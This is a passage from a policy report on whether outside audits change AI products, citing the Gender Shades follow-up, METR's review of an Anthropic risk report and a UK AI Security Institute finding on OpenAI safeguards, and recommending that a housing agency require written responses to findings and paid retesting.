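An audit that needed no special access provides the clearest evidence that outside findings can change products. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in *Actionable Auditing*. Each company had released a new version within seven months, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

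Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for Kairos's. The comparison suggests that public attention pushed the named companies to improve, although they may already have been working on new versions. Relying on publicity also has a weakness, since the companies that had not been named still had the same kind of fault.

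Most evidence about the newest AI developers comes from individual cases. By the time METR announced the weaknesses that its on-site assessor had found, Anthropic had repaired some of them. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published two versions of the review (METR, 2026). One covered the original text, and the other took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences, and METR promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions is a good way to handle a revision, because readers can see what the company changed after criticism. If METR had published only the second, the original report would have looked better than it was.

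When a developer repairs a flaw that an outside assessor found, the repair also needs to be tested. The UK AI Security Institute could not test OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer argued that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. Tests by OpenAI's other outside testers provide some evidence, but the institute had found the flaw and was in the best position to know whether the repair worked.

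These cases probably give too favourable a picture. They became public because the companies allowed it or the assessors needed no permission, so they would not include a company that ignored a confidential report. The housing agency can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the supplier to answer each finding in writing, giving either a date for the repair or a reason for refusing it. The agency should then pay the assessor to return for a day and test the repairs.
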